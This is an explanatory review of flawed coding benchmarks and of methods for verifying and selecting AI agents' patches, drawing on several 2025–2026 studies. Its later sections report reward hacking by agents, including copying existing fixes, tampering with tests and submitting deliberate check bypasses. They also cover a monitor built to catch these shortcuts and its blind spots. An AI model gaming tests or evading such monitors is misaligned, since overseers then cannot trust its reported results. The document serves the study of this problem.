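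OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task does not call for | 35.5% |
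| Tests check features that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One task asks for type-hint support in a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. Another task comes from a change that fixed three issues in the mathematics library SymPy. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three.

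The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Tests that accept wrong patches would also be among those tasks, since a lax test makes a task look easy.

Narrow tests reward a model for remembering the original fix. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the human-written patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it mentioned that the project's later release notes introduced a parameter called `edit_only`, which was required by the tests but not by the description. A scorer trained on labels from such tasks would learn to give higher scores to patches that happen to match the original.

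OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, and audited it later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit of the full set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable or too narrowly tested.

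This audit also found tests that accept incomplete fixes. The agents named this as the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%, the largest difference between the two reviews. This is probably because a missing test is harder to notice than a strange one.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes come from lax tests and others from lucky guesses. Models may also have copied some solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark after finding models that took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

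### Repair needs a solution that someone already trusts

AlphaCode's test extension used 30 correct solutions per problem, HardTestGen uses up to eight, and EvalPlus uses the benchmark's reference solution. People who ask a model to write a new program usually have no correct solution to use.

Accepted solutions can also be wrong when the suite that accepted them was weak. Suppose one of AlphaCode's 30 solutions to the second-largest-value task returns the second-last item of the sorted list. On [5,5,3] it returns 5 and the others return 3. Because the solutions disagree, the rule discards this input, which would have exposed the mistake.

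One version of He and colleagues' method needs no accepted solution. A model writes a slow program that tries every possibility, on the theory that such a program is easier to get right than a fast one. This program supplies the expected outputs for ten small, tricky inputs. An eleventh input, of maximum size, is used only to check that a candidate finishes in time. On 165 AtCoder problems, these tests accepted 17.7% of wrong programs and rejected 2.2% of correct ones, compared with 32.5% and 2.6% for tests written with AceCoder's method. For a generator that is right 20% of the time, the success formula gives precision ceilings of 58% and 43%, respectively.

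The slow program avoids mistakes that come from clever algorithms, but it doesn't correct a misreading of the task. The same is true of the slow programs that o3 wrote to check its own answers.

Repository tasks are harder to repair because each usually comes with one accepted fix and tests written to check that fix. Without a second solution to show that a test is too narrow, OpenAI had to pay engineers to read the tasks, although its agents found most of the broken tasks that the engineers found.

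## Do the remedies work for agents on whole repositories?

A programming exercise usually specifies what the function must return, but a bug report in a real software project may describe only the failure. The right fix can depend on the project's conventions or on what its maintainers agreed elsewhere, so a model that writes tests from the report can more easily get the expected behaviour wrong.

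The candidate also changes from a program to a patch, a set of edits to existing files. An agent produces the patch by reading files, running commands and revising its work over many turns, and researchers call the record of these steps a trajectory. Each attempt takes so much computation that searches draw only a few. Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, spent about $2,300 on ten attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, or about $4.60 per issue, whereas CodeT could draw 100 programs per exercise. Iyengar found no public dataset with more than about 25 labelled attempts per issue by a single agent.

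A repository offers some help with checking code that an exercise lacks. It usually comes with regression tests, which check that existing features still work. A test writer can also run a new test on the unedited code, where a good test for a bug should fail. But an agent with access to the whole project can search its environment for the answer or tamper with the tests.

### Choosing among ten patches

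CodeMonkeys is a system built to draw several patches and choose one.

1. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reads every Python file in the project and flags the relevant ones. The system does this once per issue, and all ten attempts share the result.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a script that reproduces the bug, runs it on the unedited code and revises it until it detects the bug.
3. The same model writes a patch, runs the script with and without the patch, and revises either one for up to eight rounds.
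4. After ten repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the system runs all ten scripts on all ten patches and keeps the three patches that pass the most.
5. The model compares these three. It can write new tests to tell them apart, and it sees how every patch and the unedited code behave on each test before it picks one.

The model needs permission to change the script in step 3, because a script that always reports an error would look correct in step 2.

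A random choice among the ten patches would have solved 45.8% of the issues. CodeMonkeys solved 57.4%, and at least one of the ten patches was correct for 69.8%, so selection recovered about half of the possible gain over random choice. The tests and the model's judgement both contributed. The model did worse than a plain count of tests passed when it compared all ten patches without the filter in step 4, but better with the filter. The final selection took 6% of the budget, writing the scripts took 19%, and writing the patches took 60%.

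Ehrlich and colleagues also tried spending the budget on longer attempts instead of more of them. Configurations with similar costs reached similar sample coverage. However, coverage does not reflect the risk of selecting the wrong attempt, which exists with ten short attempts but not with a single long one.

The selection step worked less well on patches from different systems. The researchers pooled CodeMonkeys' final patches with those of four leading systems from the public leaderboard. The pool contained a correct patch for 80.8% of issues. A random pick solved 60.9%, and selection solved 66.2%. That beat the best single system, at 62.8%, but was only about a quarter of the possible gain over a random pick. One likely reason is that most of these patches had already passed their own system's checks, so the wrong ones were harder to spot.

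### Combining tests with a learned score

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) drew 26 patches per issue, compared generated tests with a learned verifier on those patches, then combined the two. Its agent, a fine-tuned open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt.

For the test-based method, they trained a second agent to read the project's existing tests and write ten new ones. A patch's score is the number of new tests it passes, but it drops to zero if another patch passes more regression tests. The learned verifier is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the issue, the trajectory and the patch, and predicts YES or NO. Its score is

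P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

| Method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% |
| Learned score | 42.8% |
| Regression and generated tests | 43.7% |
| Learned score and regression tests | 47.4% |
| Learned score, regression and generated tests | 51.0% |
| At least one of the 26 patches is correct | 64.4% |

Each method alone levelled off near 43% as the number of patches grew. The tests levelled off because, on most issues, fewer than a fifth of them distinguished the top-ranked correct patch from the top-ranked wrong one. Many tests passed on the unedited code, so they did not reproduce the bug, and many others failed even on the correct fix. On a small share of issues, up to a tenth of the tests were toxic, like some that CodeT's models wrote.

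The learned score rarely produces ties, but it depends on more than the patch. Training the verifier on patches without trajectories lowered the solve rate from 42.8% to 37.6%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's written thoughts, and they show a wrong patch that it accepted while giving most attention to passages in which the agent declared success. But removing only the thoughts lowered the solve rate to 41.4%, so most of the trajectory's value probably came from the agent's commands and their results.

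The combined method discards all patches outside the top n by learned score, then ranks the rest by

tests passed + learned score

The learned score lies between 0 and 1, so after the cut it only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. Suppose three patches pass 8, 8 and 9 tests and have learned scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. If n is 2, the system drops the third patch, whose extra pass may come from a toxic test, and submits the first. The combined method solved 51.0% with the cut and 49.8% without it.

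Regression tests, which the project's developers had already written, accounted for more than half of the gain over the learned score. Generated tests added 3.6 points and were also an efficient use of extra computation. Starting from 16 patches per issue, five more runs of the test writer raised the result from 47.6% to 49.3%, while five more patches raised it to 48.4%.

### Scoring trajectories, and what has overtaken the early results

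Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, used no tests at selection time. Their verifier, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, also turns the probabilities of YES and NO into a score. They collected training trajectories from Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4 models on four sets of repository tasks and labelled each trajectory by running the task's tests, so the verifier can learn those tests' mistakes.

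The table compares the three systems on SWE-bench Verified. The baseline is one attempt, except for CodeMonkeys, where it is a random pick from the pool.

| System | Patches per issue | Baseline | After selection | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMonkeys | 10 | 45.8% | 57.4% | 21% |
| R2E-Gym | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 25% |
| SWE-RM, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 62.0% | 21% |
| SWE-RM, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 74.6% | 23% |

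Better generators have overtaken the early 2025 scores. Qwen3-Coder-Max solved more issues with one attempt than CodeMonkeys, R2E-Gym or the five-system pool did after selection. OpenAI's o3 had a reported score of 71.7% when CodeMonkeys appeared, so even perfect selection among CodeMonkeys' patches would have fallen short of it. The benefit of selection has held up better than the scores, since each system removed between a fifth and a quarter of the failures. A verifier could not have removed all the rest. Iyengar counted 26 issues that none of 175 systems submitted to the benchmark had solved. Flawed tests, which led OpenAI to abandon this benchmark in 2026, may account for some of them.

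SWE-RM verifiers trained on more than 20,000 trajectories generally improved as the number of patches grew, while some trained on fewer than 5,000 got worse. Shum and colleagues explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain an unfamiliar trajectory, and the issue goes unsolved if the verifier mistakenly gives a wrong patch the highest score. The execution-free scorer that did worse than a random pick among 64 contest programs may have failed in the same way. Increasing the training data from 25,000 to 100,000 trajectories improved selection only slightly.

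A verifier that improved selection could still fail as a training reward. Two early verifiers improved selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but reinforcement learning ran smoothly with verifier A and collapsed with verifier B. Verifier A separated correct from wrong trajectories better across the whole range of scores and was about three times better calibrated, meaning its scores were closer to the true chance of success. Comparing only two verifiers cannot establish which of these properties prevented the collapse. Training with the finished SWE-RM as the reward raised an agent's solve rate by three points over training on test results.

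### When a threshold rejects too much

Iyengar studied when an agent should withhold a patch, using patches and scores from R2E-Gym for 492 issues with 22 attempts each. With a single attempt, submitting every patch solved 32.5% of the issues, and submitting only patches that the verifier scored at least 0.5 solved 25.1%. The verifier therefore accepted about 77% of the correct patches (25.1/32.5). When it rejected a correct patch, the agent had no other patch to submit.

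Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, chose no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Averaged over one to 16 attempts, it came within 0.33 points of the best threshold in hindsight. A fixed threshold of 0.5 lost 2.62 points, and picking a random patch without filtering lost 3.58. SPLIT needed to account for the verifier's greater leniency on easy issues. A version that assumed the same error rates for every issue chose too strict a threshold at 16 attempts and lost 2.36 points.

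With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every threshold, by 4.4 points at 16 attempts. A threshold is still useful for deciding whether to submit anything. Iyengar counted an empty submission as a failure, so the results do not cover cases where a wrong patch also wastes a maintainer's time.

Pooling patches from different issues can also make a verifier look more accurate than it is. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a verifier scores a random correct patch above a random wrong one. The verifier's AUC was 0.79 when Iyengar pooled patches from all issues and 0.75 when he compared patches for the same issue. Part of the pooled figure came from recognising easy issues, which doesn't help the verifier choose between patches for the same issue. Shum and colleagues also pooled all issues, so their AUC figures may be inflated too.

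### Checking whether the tests match the request

Both learned verifiers above get their training labels from tests, and agents trained by reinforcement learning are often rewarded based on tests. The Qwen Team at Alibaba builds tasks for this kind of training from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Its pipeline keeps a test suite only if the suite fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. This shows that the suite runs and detects the change, but the suite may not check what the task description asks for.

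To filter the tasks, the Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, built an agent that judges their quality. It explores the repository, runs commands, reads the tests, and decides whether the description is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. The team's examples of bad tasks include ones with descriptions a few words long, descriptions that refer to private chats, and tests that require a spelling mistake in the output.

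The team compared several versions of the judge with human annotations. These two rows use the same model and a majority vote over three runs.

| Judge | Description clear: precision / recall | Tests match: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Task and environment only | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Also given examples and the reference patch | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Judging whether tests matched a description was harder. If precision is the share of the judge's approvals that were correct, about a quarter of the tasks it approved on this criterion had tests that did not match. The percentages fit 41 correct approvals out of 54, so the sample was small. The version with the best balance on this decision also needed the reference patch, which exists for a past pull request but not for a user's new request.

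The team then compared a model trained on the filtered tasks with one trained on unfiltered tasks. Filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. It may have helped partly by removing tasks that no model could learn from. Poor descriptions or tests were much more common among tasks that an internal model never solved than among tasks it solved often, so failure on every attempt is weak evidence that a task is hard.

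### Agents that get around the task

Even tests that match the request evaluate only the finished code, so an agent can pass them by finding an existing solution instead of working one out, or by interfering with the checks. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure.

The Qwen Team had already removed information that could reveal the fix from the task environments, and had cut network access for tasks that did not need it. An automated review of training trajectories still found several kinds of shortcut. Agents passed the tests in 60.0% of all attempts, but less often when they tampered with the checks or searched the project for clues. The team interprets this as a sign that its precautions had made these shortcuts less rewarding, but agents may instead try them when they are stuck on harder tasks. Only 4.3% of attempts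 retrieved an existing solution, but 72.3% of those passed.

The team responded with a behaviour monitor that records an agent's commands, network use and file changes, compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, and lowers the reward when one matches. Periodically during training, a reviewing agent reads recent trajectories, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and recurring new shortcuts are added to the list.

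The next table compares two models, one trained without the monitor and one trained with it. A hacked solution passes the tests but triggers the monitor, and a clean solution passes without triggering it. The last column adds the hacked and clean solutions together.

| Benchmark | Hacked solutions | Clean solutions | All that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
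| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

Someone who looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, since its average pass rate was 7.7 points higher.

Most of the 20-point rise in clean solutions came from the monitored model attempting the work itself on tasks where the unmonitored model took a shortcut, not from the model becoming a much better programmer. Without the monitor, 62% of attempts triggered no pattern, and about 65% of those passed. With it, nearly 99% triggered none, and about 61% of those passed. This comparison is rough because the two groups of attempts may differ in difficulty.

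The result also depends on which shortcuts the monitor looks for. Training penalised the same kinds of behaviour that the evaluation counted, so a solution that used an unlisted shortcut would be counted as clean. An independent audit of the clean solutions would show how many used such shortcuts.

### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

*The Verification Horizon* concludes from this and three other studies of rewards that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where "policy" means the model in training. It recommends that developers keep improving the verifier alongside the generator.

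The experiment supports only the narrower claim that one test-based reward stopped guiding one model well. In the run without the monitor, the share of clean solutions fell sharply late in training, although many patches still passed the tests. The run with the monitor avoided this drop. The team kept updating the monitor, so the comparison does not show how long one with a fixed list would have kept working.

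The rest of the paper argues that tests and scores only approximate what a person wants, and that training rewards a model for exploiting any gap between the two. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every possible program. This rules out a universal checker, but a fixed checker can still be reliable for a particular task, as Dafny's is for proofs.

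Iyengar found that a fixed test suite accepts more of a stronger generator's wrong programs, which supports part of the claim, although the precision ceiling still rose with the generator's strength. Iyengar sampled from finished models, whereas the Qwen Team trained a model on the reward itself. Training on a flawed reward may do more damage than the generator's strength alone, but the Qwen experiment cannot separate the two effects because the model became stronger by training on that reward.

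In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 projects that would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, such as rewriting a large program in another language. They tested 13 combinations of model and agent software, with five attempts per project, for 1,300 attempts in total. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts.

A language model used each trajectory and its test results to rate how suspicious the attempt was on a scale from 0 to 1. It found at least one step towards a shortcut in 13.8% of attempts. In 10.2% (132 attempts), the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass of the checks, but none of these attempts earned the reward.

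The rates depended heavily on the model. Over 200 attempts each, GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Reward hacking also varied with the agent software. In a smaller set of failed attempts classified by cause, it accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in an open-source agent program and 24% in OpenAI's own.

These rates are not directly comparable with the Qwen Team's, where 37.8% of the unmonitored model's attempts triggered the monitor, because the models, tasks and detectors all differ and the Qwen model had trained on a reward that shortcuts could earn. Before SWE-Marathon ran, an adversarial agent had also tried to cheat on each candidate project, and the researchers had repaired any project it exploited. The SWE-Marathon result is evidence that carefully built checks can withstand current agents during an evaluation, but it doesn't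 show that they would hold up as a training reward.

Such checks take a lot of work to build, and long tasks limit how many candidates a search can draw. Attempts on SWE-Marathon used 27.2 million tokens on average, and some cost hundreds of dollars, so drawing ten candidates for one project could cost thousands. The agents also checked their own work poorly. Of the 526 failures the researchers attributed to the agent, 524 showed signs of inadequate validation.

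The audit finds only shortcuts that leave traces in the trajectory or set off one of the benchmark's checks, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. Likewise, the finding that no bypass succeeded covers only the 132 that the audit identified.
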